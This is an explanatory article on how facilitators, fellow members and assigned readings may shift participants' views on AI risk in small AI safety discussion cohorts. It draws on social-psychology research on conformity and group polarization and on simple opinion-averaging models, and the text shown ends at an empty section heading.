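# Facilitator and peer influence in small AI safety discussion cohorts

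## What an AI safety discussion cohort is, and what it means for one to influence its members

An AI safety discussion cohort is a fixed group of about four to nine people who meet regularly, usually once a week, to discuss set readings about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. A facilitator leads the sessions. AI safety is the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, including human extinction, and cohort courses are now a common way to enter it. Estimates of the danger differ enormously, even among people who have studied it for years. A newcomer whose views change during a two-month cohort may have learned something, or may have drifted toward the opinions of the facilitator, the other members or whoever chose the readings, and an observer can't easily distinguish between the two.

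### A typical week

BlueDot Impact trains people to work in AI safety. In its free online course *Technical AI Safety*, each participant spends two to three hours a week reading and writing, then joins around eight others on Zoom for a two-hour discussion. Its entry course, *AGI Strategy*, requires three hours of preparation. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI that can do the intellectual work humans do.) BlueDot also offers each course in an intensive form that covers the same content in five or six days. Sessions elsewhere can be shorter, as in the online course *AI Safety, Ethics and Society*, where facilitators lead a weekly video call of an hour and a half.

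BlueDot describes the facilitator as an AI safety expert who will answer technical questions and "challenge your assumptions". On the page for *AGI Strategy*, it tells applicants that they will leave with "an opinion on which threats matter". A change of view is therefore part of what these courses offer, and whether it counts against a course depends on what caused it.

### Where the format came from

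The format is older than the AI safety courses and comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out by evidence and argument how to do the most good. Harvard's student group had run a "fellowship" in some form since about 2012. In 2018 it reorganised the programme into nine weeks, each with about an hour of reading, a short form to fill in and an hour's discussion over dinner. Groups at several other American universities soon copied it. EA Forum's *Introductory fellowship* describes the general pattern as six to ten weeks of readings and discussion in groups of three to ten, and places it in the early or middle part of a local group's "funnel". The Harvard organisers likewise regarded the fellowship as their main way of gaining members, so from early on the format was used for recruitment as well as teaching.

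In 2020, the only regular AI safety activity in Cambridge, England, was an open reading group where people discussed a paper or blog post they had read. Newcomers often lacked the background to follow the discussion and did not come back. That November, the researcher Richard Ngo offered to write a structured curriculum, and in early 2021 he and another researcher, Evan Hubinger, each led a trial cohort of five. The summer round of the programme, AGI Safety Fundamentals, took 168 participants and 28 facilitators through seven weeks of discussion. The organisers ranked participants by prior knowledge of AI safety, machine learning skill and career stage, and grouped similar people together. This probably improved the discussions, but it also means that the cohorts differed before the first session, so a later difference between two cohorts may not have come from the sessions themselves.

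BlueDot Impact later ran the courses as AI Safety Fundamentals, and says it has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022. Facilitator training also grew from an optional one-hour workshop in summer 2021. BlueDot Impact's *Why facilitate?* describes two weeks of training, at about four hours a week, on how to facilitate rather than on AI safety.

By 2026 the format had spread into many local versions. BlueDot allows university and local groups to run its curricula independently, and one applicant it had not admitted to *AGI Strategy* began organising a reading group on the same curriculum. At MIT, MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) runs for eight weeks in small sections led by teaching assistants. It sets no work outside the meetings, so members encounter the arguments and each other's reactions at the same time. Lens Academy's *If Everyone Reads It, Nobody Dies* announces a six-week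 course on a single book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The course accepts everyone and includes an AI tutor and a weekly facilitated meeting. A member who becomes more pessimistic during that course may have been influenced mostly by the book's pessimistic argument and only a little by the group.

### What members might change their minds about

Most people's overall view of AI risk depends on their answers to a few narrower questions. A crux position is a person's answer to one of these questions, and changing it would change their overall view.

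The clearest list comes from a project in which people who disagreed spent eight weeks looking for the source of the disagreement. As Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes, 11 "concerned" participants and 11 "skeptics" read, forecast and argued in April and May 2023. At the start the median concerned participant put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25%, and the median skeptic at 0.10%. The groups turned out to differ on how long it will take for AI to far exceed human abilities, on how commonly AI systems will develop goals that might lead to human extinction, on whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for an advanced AI, and on how well society will respond. (The institute itself keeps the word "crux" for something narrower, a forecasting question, usually one that resolves by 2030, whose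 answer would shift people's estimates.)

Optimists and pessimists about AI often agree on more than their reputations suggest, which makes their remaining key disagreements easier to see. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint essay in Asterisk from both sides, compares two opposed pieces from 2025. *AI 2027* considers it more likely than not that AI able to do virtually everything humans can will arrive within a decade, while *AI as Normal Technology* does not expect it soon. *AI 2027* expects AI that automates its own research to improve explosively, but *AI as Normal Technology* expects a shortage of real-world data and other outside bottlenecks to hold it back. Both want ways to restrain AI systems that do not depend on alignment (training the systems to act in line with human values), though *AI 2027* expects such restraints to fail as systems become increasingly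 superhuman.

A participant's views on these cruxes can change independently. Someone might finish a course expecting powerful AI ten years sooner than before but also more confident that society can cope, and a single question about overall concern would show no change. It is therefore better for a study of influence to ask about each crux separately.

### Four terms for influence

Social psychologists distinguish two reasons why people move toward the views of others. The standard definitions come from Deutsch and Gerard's 1955 paper, *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*. Informational influence is influence to accept what another person says "as evidence about reality". Normative influence is influence to conform to another's positive expectations, which in practice means going along to be accepted or to avoid disapproval.

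Suppose a participant thinks engineers could always switch off a dangerous system, but becomes less sure after another member, who works on cloud infrastructure, explains how a program can copy itself across many machines. This influence is informational. It would be normative if the participant instead voiced this view in week three, saw two members exchange a smile, and in week four kept quiet or agreed with the others. Most real sessions will contain both, and Deutsch and Gerard remarked that the two commonly occur together. They also noted that group members tend to trust one another's judgments more than outsiders' because they have seen how reliable the others are and come to believe in their good intentions, as cohort members can over eight weeks of meetings.

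The other two terms describe whether a member's belief changes. Public compliance means saying what the group says without believing it, while private acceptance means a change of view that persists when nobody is watching. Suppose a participant hears three others say about 20% and then tells the cohort "I'd say 20%". If the participant writes 2% on an anonymous form that evening, they have complied. If they write 20% on the form, and still do some months later, they have accepted the view.

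An experiment with schoolchildren shows how much public agreement can differ from private belief. Kelman (1953), in *Attitude Change as a Function of Response Restriction*, studied 246 pupils in nine seventh-grade classes in New Haven. They heard a short talk that favoured jungle comics over the superhero comics most of them were expected to prefer, then wrote essays giving their own opinion. Some classes were free to write what they liked and were offered no reward for agreeing. Others were promised a reward for everybody who agreed with the speaker, or were told that only a few of those who agreed would get one. Kelman (2006), in *Interests, Relationships, Identities*, reported that the essays agreed with the speaker most often where the reward was certain, while separate questionnaires showed the largest change of attitude where the pressure was lighter. The experiment was not about AI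 risk, and facilitators don't offer prizes for agreeing, but the result is a reason not to infer members' private beliefs from what they say in a session.

Textbooks tend to match each type of influence with one type of change. For example, BCcampus' *Influencing and Conforming* states that informational influence normally ends in private acceptance. Kelman came to think a two-way division was too simple, because some people sincerely adopt a belief but hold it only as long as a relationship supports it. He called this identification and placed it between compliance and internalization, in which the belief becomes part of a person's own values. In a later experiment, he played Black college freshmen one of four taped interviews about the Supreme Court's 1954 decision on school segregation. When the speaker's influence rested on control over rewards, the students showed the new attitude only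 if he would see their answers. An attractive speaker's influence lasted even when he would not see them, but only while the students had him in mind. A credible speaker's influence required neither condition.

A cohort can contain all three sources of influence at once. The facilitator has an expert's credibility. Members may like each other and hope to join the community the course introduces them to. BlueDot Impact says it scouts for promising participants during its courses, introduces people to hiring managers and gives grants, so participants who want a career in the field have a practical reason to make a good impression. None of this proves that anyone adjusts their opinions to please others, but it does affect how influence should be measured. An anonymous survey in the last week can detect compliance, but it can't show whether a belief fades after the group disperses.

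### Five explanations for a changed view

A person's views may change during a course because of the readings, the facilitator, the other members, or events in the world. People who finish a course may also hold different views from those who never joined or who dropped out because the groups already differed before the course.

Readings can change people's views considerably without a group. In a pilot study by Noah Wilson, 52% of subjects became moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic AI risk after reading a three-minute article. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) used a stronger design, giving AI experts one of four passages at random. One passage, included for comparison, was a magazine article that mentions neither AGI nor existential risk. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) The choice of readings also determines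 which cruxes come up. One participant in the early 2021 round had assumed that a superintelligent AI must pursue goals, and learned only from a required reading that this was an open question. When a different reading on that question later became optional, the participant did not dispute the choice but pointed out that the remaining required texts took such goals for granted, and Ngo swapped in one that discusses the question. If readings alone change members' views, cohorts with the same curriculum should shift by similar amounts whoever leads them.

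A facilitator can change members' views through argument, through expertise, or by deciding how much time each objection gets, and written session plans shape some of those decisions. If facilitators have influence, cohorts should drift toward the views their own facilitators held beforehand. Members influenced by their peers should instead move toward what the rest of their cohort thought at the start, even where that was far from the facilitator's position. Separating the two effects requires a record of everyone's views, including the facilitator's, before the first session.

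Outside events can also change members' views, and they affect all cohorts at once, as well as people outside them. An AI company may release a striking new model in week four, or report a serious accident. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20% over eight weeks, yet many participants did not credit their updates to the arguments they had heard there. A comparison group that never took the course would help separate its effects from those of outside events. An intensive version would also help somewhat, because less can happen in five days than in five weeks, though people who can free up a whole week probably differ from those who take the longer course.

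Selection can make a cohort's views appear to shift when nobody has changed their mind. For example, if five members rate their concern at 7 on a scale from 0 to 10 and three rate theirs at 3, the average is 5.5. If the three least concerned drop out, the average rises to 7. Comparing each person's answers with their own earlier ones removes that error, but the results may still be skewed because people whom the course failed to persuade may be less likely to fill in the last survey. Dropout is common enough to matter. AI Safety Collab (2025), which supports courses run by local groups, reports a completion rate of 63% in earlier rounds. Selection also begins before the first week. BlueDot describes *AGI Strategy* as being for people who already doubt that the companies building AGI have a serious plan, and Yale's effective altruism fellowship, according to Dwight Hall's *Yale Effective Altruism*,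 looks for applicants "eager to update their beliefs". Such people may be easier to persuade than the general public, or may already have changed their views considerably before joining.

### Which way people move, and when they should

A cohort's influence can make members less worried about AI risk as well as more worried. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys taken before and after a talk and discussion at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares co-wrote. Among attendees with little prior familiarity, 60% raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. Among self-described experts, 20% lowered their estimate and none raised it. A cohort with a sceptical facilitator, or a member who knows the counterarguments well, could make a worried newcomer calmer.

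A participant can move toward someone else's view and still be thinking independently. If a facilitator has worked on a problem for five years and a participant has read about it for five hours, the participant has good reason to give the facilitator's judgment some weight, even before hearing every argument behind it. How much weight depends on what the facilitator's opinion adds to the evidence the participant already has. Five members who agree after reading the same essay provide less evidence than five who reached the same view independently. Similarly, a facilitator whose confidence comes mostly from colleagues who share it adds less than their years of experience suggest. Sensible deference and social pressure can produce the same survey response, so researchers need private answers, participants' reasons and later follow-up to tell them apart.

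The evidence on how cohorts influence their members is mostly indirect. It comes from theories of group influence, laboratory experiments on conformity, and field studies of moderators and discussion groups on other subjects. The evidence on AI safety courses themselves consists of session plans, surveys taken before and after the course, and first-hand accounts from participants, facilitators and organisers. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a controlled trial of AI safety cohorts. Such a trial could randomly assign applicants to a cohort or to the same readings alone, or randomly assign cohorts to facilitators whose views were on record beforehand.

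## How a discussion group can change its members' views

There is no controlled trial to go on, but social psychologists have proposed several theories of how discussion changes people's minds, which give some idea of what to look for. Most of these theories suggest that members of a cohort whose readings mostly argue that AI is dangerous would become more worried. The theories differ on the cause, and therefore on what would happen if an organiser changed who was in the group or what it discussed.

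### Evidence and approval

Deutsch and Gerard predicted that normative influence would be stronger among people who form a group than among people who merely happen to be together. They expected it to be weaker when answers are anonymous or when people commit to a judgment before hearing anyone else's. They also predicted that people who are unsure of their own judgment would be more open to both kinds of influence. Their experiment, in which students judged the lengths of lines, supported these predictions.

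Newcomers to AI risk are usually very unsure, which should make them easy to influence. But a further hypothesis, which the experiment did not test, is that when a question looks hard for everyone, a person has no reason to trust the others' judgment more than their own. Informational influence should then stay weak until something raises their confidence in the others, such as agreement among several unsure people or a facilitator's reputation as an expert. Normative influence doesn't require this confidence, because someone who thinks the whole cohort is guessing may still prefer to go along with it.

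If the readings mostly argue that the risk is high, informational influence should move members toward that conclusion in their private answers as much as in their public ones. Normative influence should move them toward whatever opinion the group approves of, which may be different. For example, a cohort of machine learning students could read warnings for eight weeks and still find alarm slightly embarrassing, in which case their wish for approval would keep them calm.

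### Why a like-minded group may become more extreme

Discussion among people who already lean the same way often moves their average view further in that direction. Psychologists call this group polarization, even though the group doesn't split into opposing camps. The two classic explanations correspond roughly to informational and normative influence.

Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur developed the informational explanation, persuasive arguments theory. According to the summary by Gabbay, Kelly and colleagues in *Rhetorically-Induced Group Polarization in Small Opinion Networks* (2017), people on the same side of an issue usually have different reasons for their position, and discussion gives each of them the others' reasons. For example, five members might each arrive with two arguments that AI is dangerous and one that it isn't. If the ten worrying arguments are all different and everyone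 has the same reassuring one ("we could just switch it off"), each member leaves with ten arguments on one side and one on the other. *Opinion Polarization by Learning from Social Feedback* (2017) attributes a similar account to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in which a like-minded group draws on a limited pool of arguments that already favours its side.

The theory implies that if all five members of a cohort took their three arguments from the same assigned essay, the discussion would add nothing, because each would leave with the three they brought. One-sided readings should therefore change members' views mostly before the session starts. Any further change during the session should depend on what members know from elsewhere, and one person with an objection nobody else has heard could bring the average back down.

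Social comparison theory, the normative explanation, holds that members can shift without hearing any arguments. The group admires positions toward one end of the scale, and members adjust once they see where everyone else stands. A participant whose estimate is 10% might have thought of themselves as someone who takes AI risk seriously. On learning that the others are at 15 or 20%, they would have to move up to keep thinking so. Sharing estimates at the start of a session should therefore be enough to produce the shift. The direction depends on what the cohort admires, so in a group that values hard-headed scepticism, sharing the same estimates could lower everyone's.

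Burnstein and Vinokur maintained in *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* that arguments alone can explain polarization. They were replying to Sanders and Baron, who thought that social comparison supplies the motive to shift and arguments make the shift easier. The two theories are hard to separate in a like-minded group because they predict the same thing, but their predictions differ when a group starts evenly split. Comparison should then drive the halves further apart, whereas an exchange of unfamiliar arguments should bring them together. Vinokur and Burnstein found in *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* that the halves mostly came together. On that evidence, three worried members and three sceptics in a cohort should end up closer in their views than they began.

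*Opinion Network Modeling and Experiment* (2020) points out that both theories predict a shift for every like-minded group on a matter of judgment, regardless of how its members' opinions are distributed. Neither theory can explain why one such group would shift a lot and another hardly at all. In *The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions*, Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) found support for the idea that part of the shift comes from people repeating their own opinions. A facilitator who asks for everyone's risk estimate every week may be strengthening those estimates by having members repeat them.

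### Belonging to the group

John Turner and his colleagues thought the division into evidence and approval was incomplete. If group pressure works only through the wish for approval, people who go along with a group never come to believe what they say. Turner's self-categorization theory is based on the idea that people define themselves partly by the groups they belong to. Spears (2021), in *Social Influence and Group Identity*, explains that people who identify with a group assume its other members see the world much as they do, and so treat them as a good source of information when they are unsure. Turner called this referent informational influence. Through it, people can come to accept a view privately even when no one fears disapproval.

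A group's view depends partly on whom the group compares itself with. Hogg, Turner and Davidson (1990), in *Polarized Norms and Social Frames of Reference*, predicted that a group would shift toward caution when confronted with a more reckless group. A cohort that spends an evening discussing careless remarks by AI executives might come to think of itself as the people who worry, and become more worried. If the same cohort reads a very pessimistic author and finds him hysterical, it might come to think of itself as the sensible people, and its estimates of AI risk could fall after a reading meant to raise them.

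The theory also implies that members who feel they belong to the group should change their views more than those who treat the course as a class. Spears reports that a dissenting minority tends to have more influence when the majority regards it as part of the group. So a sceptic who clearly shares the cohort's aims should change more minds than one who dismisses the subject.

This makes private acceptance harder to interpret. If a participant still reports a changed view on an anonymous form six months later, fear of disapproval probably didn't cause the change. But they might have adopted the view because people like them believed it, similar to what Kelman called identification.

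### Which question the group discusses

A group can also shift because of the question it is discussing, even if nobody offers a new argument. Gabbay and colleagues worked this out for trios of American football fans deciding how much to bet on a team to beat the bookmakers' forecast. Suppose three fans want to bet $1, $4 and $7 on the same team. By the paper's formula, with its estimate of how much fans dislike risk, those bets correspond to chances of winning of about 57, 72 and 80%. Although the bets are evenly spaced, the $4 fan's probability is only 8 points from the $7 fan's and 15 points from the $1 fan's. When the three talk about probabilities, the two bigger bettors find that they nearly agree and settle on about $5.50. The third goes along, so the average bet rises from $4 to about $5.50.

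Fans also tend to discuss whether a team will win, because that is easier to judge than whether it will win by more than eight points. Gabbay and colleagues expected this substitution to produce a larger shift among fans backing the favourite than among fans backing the underdog. Among the 160 trios that reached agreement, those backing the favourite raised their average bet by $1.44, while those backing the underdog raised theirs by $0.19. Both kinds of trio were equally like-minded at the start, and neither classic theory predicts the difference between them.

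Two cohorts with the same readings, led by facilitators with the same opinions, could reach different views because their sessions opened with different questions. Suppose a facilitator asks whether an AI far more capable than people could defeat them if it tried. This is easier to answer than how likely a catastrophe is, and members who put that risk at 10% and 30% may both say yes and feel that they agree. A member who puts it at 1% and doubts that anyone will build such a system has little to contribute, but would have plenty to say if the facilitator asked what might stop it from being built.

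### A cohort in numbers

Unlike these theories, averaging models give a figure for how far eight weeks of discussion might move someone, but they ignore nearly everything else about the discussion. The best known is the statistician Morris DeGroot's 1974 model. In it, each person repeatedly replaces their opinion with a weighted average of their own opinion and those of the people they listen to, using fixed weights that add up to 1 (Wolitzky, 2022, *The DeGroot Learning Model*).

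Suppose five participants put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 2, 5, 10, 13 and 20%. Their mean is 10% and their range, the gap between highest and lowest, is 18 points. The facilitator thinks the risk is 30% and doesn't budge. Each week a participant's new estimate is 0.7 of their own current estimate, plus 0.1 of the facilitator's, plus 0.2 of the participants' mean:

new estimate = 0.7 × own + 0.1 × 30 + 0.2 × mean

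After one week, the participant at 2% has moved to 1.4 + 3 + 2 = 6.4%. The one at 20% has moved to 14 + 3 + 2 = 19%, because the rest of the group lowers the estimate more than the facilitator raises it. The mean has risen to 12%. It moves a tenth of the remaining distance to 30% each week, so after eight weeks it is 30 − 20 × 0.9⁸, or about 21.4%. The range shrinks to 0.7 of its size each week, so the five participants' estimates, which initially differed by up to a factor of ten, end within about 1 point of each other, at 21 or 22%.

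Changing the source of influence gives different results:

| What participants average in each week | Mean after eight weeks | Range after eight weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Facilitator at 30% (0.1) and peers (0.2) | 21.4% | 1.0 points |
| Peers only (0.2) | 10.0% | 3.0 points |
| A text that puts the risk at 30% (0.1), no group | 21.4% | 7.7 points |
| Facilitator at 5% (0.1) and peers (0.2) | 7.2% | 1.0 points |

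The first and third rows have the same mean, so an organiser whose surveys before and after the course showed the average rising from 10% to 21.4% could not tell whether the facilitator or the reading caused the rise. Surveying more participants would not help as long as every facilitator agreed with the reading.

The ranges differ, but a second model shows why using them instead is risky. *Social influence and opinions* (Friedkin and Johnsen, 1990) presents a model in which whatever shaped people's first opinions continues to affect them throughout. DeGroot's model is a limiting case of this one. Opinions can stop changing before the group agrees, and each member's final opinion is a weighted average of everyone's first opinions. Suppose that each week participants in the first cohort give a weight of 0.8 to the estimate from the formula above and 0.2 to the estimate they gave before the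 course. After eight weeks their mean is about 15.3% and their range is about 8.3 percentage points, slightly wider than when people read alone. Lasting disagreement therefore doesn't rule out influence by the facilitator.

Comparing cohorts with different facilitators works better. In the DeGroot version, cohorts that start out identical end about 14 points apart if one facilitator is at 30% and the other at 5%. In the Friedkin-Johnsen version, they end about 6.6 points apart. If only the text matters, they don't diverge. The comparison is misleading if organisers sort participants by experience, as AGI Safety Fundamentals did, or give the keenest groups to the most worried facilitators.

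Peer influence can raise the share of variation in opinion that lies between cohorts rather than within them, which statisticians call the intraclass correlation. In a hypothetical example with ten people, two cohorts have the same spread of opinion, but one starts from a mean of 10% and the other from 20%. The share is about 39% at the start. If everyone only reads the text, the differences between and within cohorts shrink in proportion, so the share stays at 39%. If everyone only listens to their peers, each cohort gathers around its own starting mean, and the share rises to about 96%. Real data would be much noisier. A facilitator can also raise the share, so a high figure is evidence of an effect from the sessions, but it can't be used to identify who caused it.

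A shift toward the peers' average also doesn't show why people changed their views. They may have persuaded one another rather than conformed to a group norm. Friedkin and Johnsen warned that such an effect is not evidence of conformity to a norm, because it also appears in groups that have no norm and whose final opinions are scattered. Friedkin and Cook (1990), in *Peer Group Influence*, likewise used the peer average to measure influence whether or not the group has a norm.

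### What the averages leave out

The weights in the example are invented. Nobody has measured how much an AI safety participant's estimate moves toward a facilitator's in a week, and with a weight of 0.02 the estimates in the table would change much less. Real weights would vary between people, and probably from week to week as members got to know each other. The arithmetic also assumes that nobody leaves, which is a poor fit for courses that lose a third or more of their participants. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (Proskurnikov and Tempo, 2017) makes the same assumption for all the models it covers.

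A more serious problem is that the model contains no arguments. Assaad, Fuchs and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks*, point out that models of this kind track a single opinion without any reasons for it, and usually without a true answer to compare it with. The model can therefore show members moving toward a facilitator's view, but not whether they learned something or simply deferred. A facilitator who explains a decisive experiment and one who sighs whenever somebody disagrees could have the same weight of 0.1 and produce the same table.

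It also exaggerates the influence of distant opinions. In the example, the facilitator influences the participant at 2% most, because their opinions are furthest apart. In practice, that participant may decide that the facilitator isn't credible. In Gabbay and colleagues' model, people mostly accept messages from positions fairly close to their own and become harder to persuade as they meet others who agree with them. A facilitator at 30% might then persuade the participants at 13% and 20% but have no influence on the one at 2%.

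Banisch and Shamon (2022), in *Biased processing and opinion polarization*, found that people strongly tend to rate arguments as more persuasive when they fit their current view. In their model of group discussion, a weak bias of this kind made groups settle faster, but a strong one left them stuck in two opposed camps. A cohort with one-sided readings and a couple of stubborn sceptics could settle quickly or stay divided.

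### When deferring is reasonable

It can still be reasonable to move toward other people's views. Spears imagines someone alone in a foreign forest who sees a rabbit bolt from something out of sight. It is sensible to be wary, because the rabbit may have noticed something the walker hasn't. If four more rabbits bolt because they saw the first one run, the walker still has evidence from only one sighting.

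Assaad and colleagues measure the strength of an argument or a piece of evidence by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Multiplying the odds on the claim by this ratio gives the new odds. Suppose a participant gives a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, to the claim that advanced AI systems are likely to acquire harmful goals. Suppose also that a thoughtful person is twice as likely to believe the claim if it is true as if it is false. Hearing that one such person believes it should raise the participant's odds to 2 to 9, a probability of about 18%. Hearing the same from five such people who came to believe it independently should double the odds five times, to 32 to 9, or about 78%.

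If all five believe the claim because of the same essay, their agreement is roughly as much evidence as one person's, and the participant's estimate should stop near 18%. If the participant has also read the essay and already taken it into account, the five add almost nothing, and the estimate should stay close to 10%. This is usual in a cohort, where everyone has just read the same thing. Agreement from members who were worried before they applied is also weak evidence, because they would probably have voiced the same worry whether or not the claim was true.

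The five do add some evidence if they have checked the argument. If two software engineers look hard for a flaw in an argument about how programs copy themselves and don't find one, that is a reason to trust it. Their failure to find a flaw in an argument about evolution is weaker evidence, because they might not have recognised one.

Repetition causes a similar problem with facilitators. In the worked example, participants average in the facilitator's 30% eight times, although the facilitator has learned nothing new since the first week. By the end, about 57% of the participants' mean estimate comes from the facilitator. If they had given the facilitator's opinion a tenth of the weight and counted it only once, their mean would have risen from 10% to 12% and stayed there. The other members unintentionally make this worse. When a participant hears four peers say 18% in week five, those estimates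 already partly reflect the facilitator's.

People who think AI risk is negligible rarely volunteer to lead a course on it, so a facilitator's worry is not very informative by itself. Their reasons may be more informative, as may a good record on questions that have since been settled, though nobody has such a record on AI catastrophe itself. How much weight a facilitator's view deserves also depends on the question. A participant could reasonably take a facilitator's word on how often current models mislead the people testing them, if the facilitator has run those tests, but trust the same person's guess about how governments will respond in the 2030s much less.

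## Laboratory experiments on conformity, dissent and group discussion

People do not always give others' opinions the weight those opinions deserve. Since the 1930s, psychologists have measured how much others' opinions influence people, usually by putting someone in a small group, controlling what the others say and recording the person's response. This control lets researchers show that the group caused a change, which surveys before and after a course cannot show. But most of these groups met only once or a few times, often to judge something that did not matter to the participants.

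### Asch's lines

Asch (1956), in *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, seated a male college student in a classroom with seven to nine others who appeared to be fellow volunteers but were confederates, secretly working with the experimenter. The experimenter showed them a card with one vertical line and another with three, and each person in turn called out which of the three matched the single line. In 12 of the 18 rounds, the confederates all gave the same wrong answer. The student sat next to last, so he heard nearly all of their answers before giving his own.

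The right answer was easy to see. Of 37 other students who wrote down their answers without hearing anyone else's, 35 made no mistakes. The 123 students who faced a majority that was wrong in 12 rounds made errors in 36.8% of those rounds. Twenty-nine of them (24%) never went along with the majority, while six went along with it all 12 times. Asch thought the independence deserved as much attention as the conformity, since nearly two thirds of the answers were still correct.

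Asch interviewed every student afterwards. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955) reports that some quickly decided that they were wrong and the others right, while some went along to avoid spoiling the results. Others took the disagreement as a sign of some defect in themselves, which they tried to hide. Several suspected that the majority were just following the first speaker, but went along anyway. Everyone who yielded underestimated how often they had done so. If the same is true of cohort members, someone who says the group had little effect on them may be sincerely mistaken.

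Like the students in Asch's groups, the members of a cohort answer aloud, and there are enough of them to exert pressure. Asch's students made errors 3.6% of the time against one opponent, 13.6% against two and 31.8% against three, and adding more opponents made little further difference. But nobody coaches the members of a cohort to agree, and they normally give reasons, which Asch's confederates never did. The largest difference is that cohort members can't check the answer by looking at a card, as Asch's students could. This could make conformity more common, because a newcomer can defer to the group about AI risk without disregarding what they see.

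Asch also tested whether people would eventually give in if the pressure continued. He gave 19 students 36 critical rounds in a row, and they made about as many errors in the last third as in the first. Most of those who started out independent stayed that way. This is weak evidence about an eight-week course, where the others may bring new arguments every week, but it suggests that hearing the same disagreement repeatedly need not wear people down. In the averaging models, by contrast, every week of exposure moves members further.

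### One ally, and answers on paper

Asch found that students made only a quarter as many errors when one other person in the room broke the majority's unanimity by giving correct answers throughout. Errors fell even when the dissenter was wrong. In another version, a confederate always chose a line that was further from the correct length than the majority's choice, and the students' errors fell to 9%. Students generally felt warmly toward a partner who answered correctly, but denied that he was the reason for their independence.

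This may be Asch's most useful result for understanding cohorts, because they are seldom unanimous about everything. A member who doubts that AI systems will develop harmful goals may find it easier to say so after someone else has questioned the timelines, even though the two doubts are largely unrelated.

The effect of losing an ally depended on how it happened. In one version, the partner answered correctly for six rounds and then joined the majority. During those six rounds, 18 of 27 students made no errors, but after the partner switched, errors jumped to about the level of students who had never had a partner. Errors rose less when the partner left for an appointment with the dean. A cohort's last sceptic might also find it harder to keep disagreeing when a fellow sceptic changes sides than when one drops out. But unlike the partner in the experiment, a sceptic who changes sides in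 a cohort can explain why, and the explanation may be a good reason to reconsider.

Asch had 14 students who arrived "late" listen to the majority and write down their own answers. Their error rate was 12.5%, about a third of the usual rate, and none followed the majority when it chose the most obviously wrong line. Much of the conformity among students who answered aloud was therefore probably public compliance. The written answers were not completely private, though, because 13 of the 14 students assumed that the experimenter would compare them with the majority's. A course survey that asks for names has the same weakness if participants expect the organisers to read it.

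Later evidence about privacy is less clear. Bond and Smith (1996), in *Culture and Conformity*, combined 133 experiments that used Asch's task. Among the American experiments, they found no significant difference in conformity between those where the majority would learn the participant's answer and those where it would not. However, only 14 of the 133 kept the answer from the majority, and because different researchers ran the experiments, other differences between them could have affected the comparison. Asch's own comparison was small but more direct, and Deutsch and Gerard's experiment supports its result. Anonymous surveys are therefore still a sensible precaution, though they may remove less of the group's influence than Asch's result suggests.

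### Replications, payment and political opinions

Bond and Smith found an average error rate of 29% across the 133 experiments they reviewed, and 25% in those that copied Asch's procedure most closely. Conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s, and it was lower in countries whose culture values the individual over the group. In the American experiments, people conformed less to a majority they regarded as outsiders, but it made little difference whether the majority were friends or strangers. Bond and Smith suggest that students probably see other students as part of their own group even when they have never met. If so, cohort members could influence one another in the first week, before they become friends.

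Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment at the University of Bern with five confederates in each group and analysed data from 202 participants. The error rate was 33% without payment and 25% in a randomly chosen half of the groups, where participants earned one Swiss franc for each correct answer. Scores on a short intelligence test had no significant relationship with conformity, so selecting clever applicants may not protect a course from it.

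The participants then answered five yes-or-no questions about Swiss politics, again after hearing most of the confederates. When the group said that trade unions should have more power, 72% of participants agreed, compared with 29% when the group said they shouldn't. The average gap over the five questions was 38 percentage points. Every participant heard a group before answering, so this gap combines a pull toward yes in some groups with a pull toward no in the others. If the two pulls were equally strong, each moved about 19 in every 100 people away from the answer they would have given alone.

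In the 1950s, Richard Crutchfield compared people under group pressure with people answering alone. According to Franzen and Mader, he asked whether a society may suspend free speech when it feels threatened. Of the 40 people who answered alone, 19% agreed, compared with 58% of the 50 under group pressure. The answers were anonymous, so fear of the others' disapproval is a less likely explanation than in the Bern experiment.

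Political questions resemble cruxes about AI more than line lengths do, and the people in Bern may have thought about those questions as little as many newcomers have thought about AI. Franzen and Mader point out that they used fairly moderate statements and that people might resist more on subjects closer to their identity. They recorded only what participants said in front of the group. However, Mallinson and Hatemi (2018), in *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change*, report that an experiment by Levitan and Verhulst found a change in political attitudes that persisted after people had faced a group that unanimously opposed them.

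Paying people for accuracy sometimes makes them conform more. In an experiment by Robert Baron and colleagues that Franzen and Mader describe, 90 people tried to identify or describe men they had seen, after two confederates had given wrong answers. A chance to win $20 roughly halved conformity, to 15%, when the task was easy, but increased it when the task was hard. The sample was small, but an online experiment with 391 people answering trivia questions also found that payment made them choose the most popular answer more often. People who badly want to be right may rely more on others when they can't work out the answer themselves. Participants in AI safety courses often care a lot about getting the question right, which could make them more open to the group's influence.

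Mallinson and Hatemi's experiment was closer to a cohort session because participants could talk to each other. The 58 participants gave an opinion on a local political issue before and after the experiment. Of those who spent 30 to 45 minutes in a face-to-face discussion, 38% changed their opinion, compared with 8% of those who instead read information that contradicted it. The 30-point difference is large, but social pressure may not explain all of it, because a discussion also lets people ask questions and hear answers to their own objections. The results of a trial that compared AI safety cohorts with reading alone would be ambiguous in the same way.

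### Estimates that nobody can check

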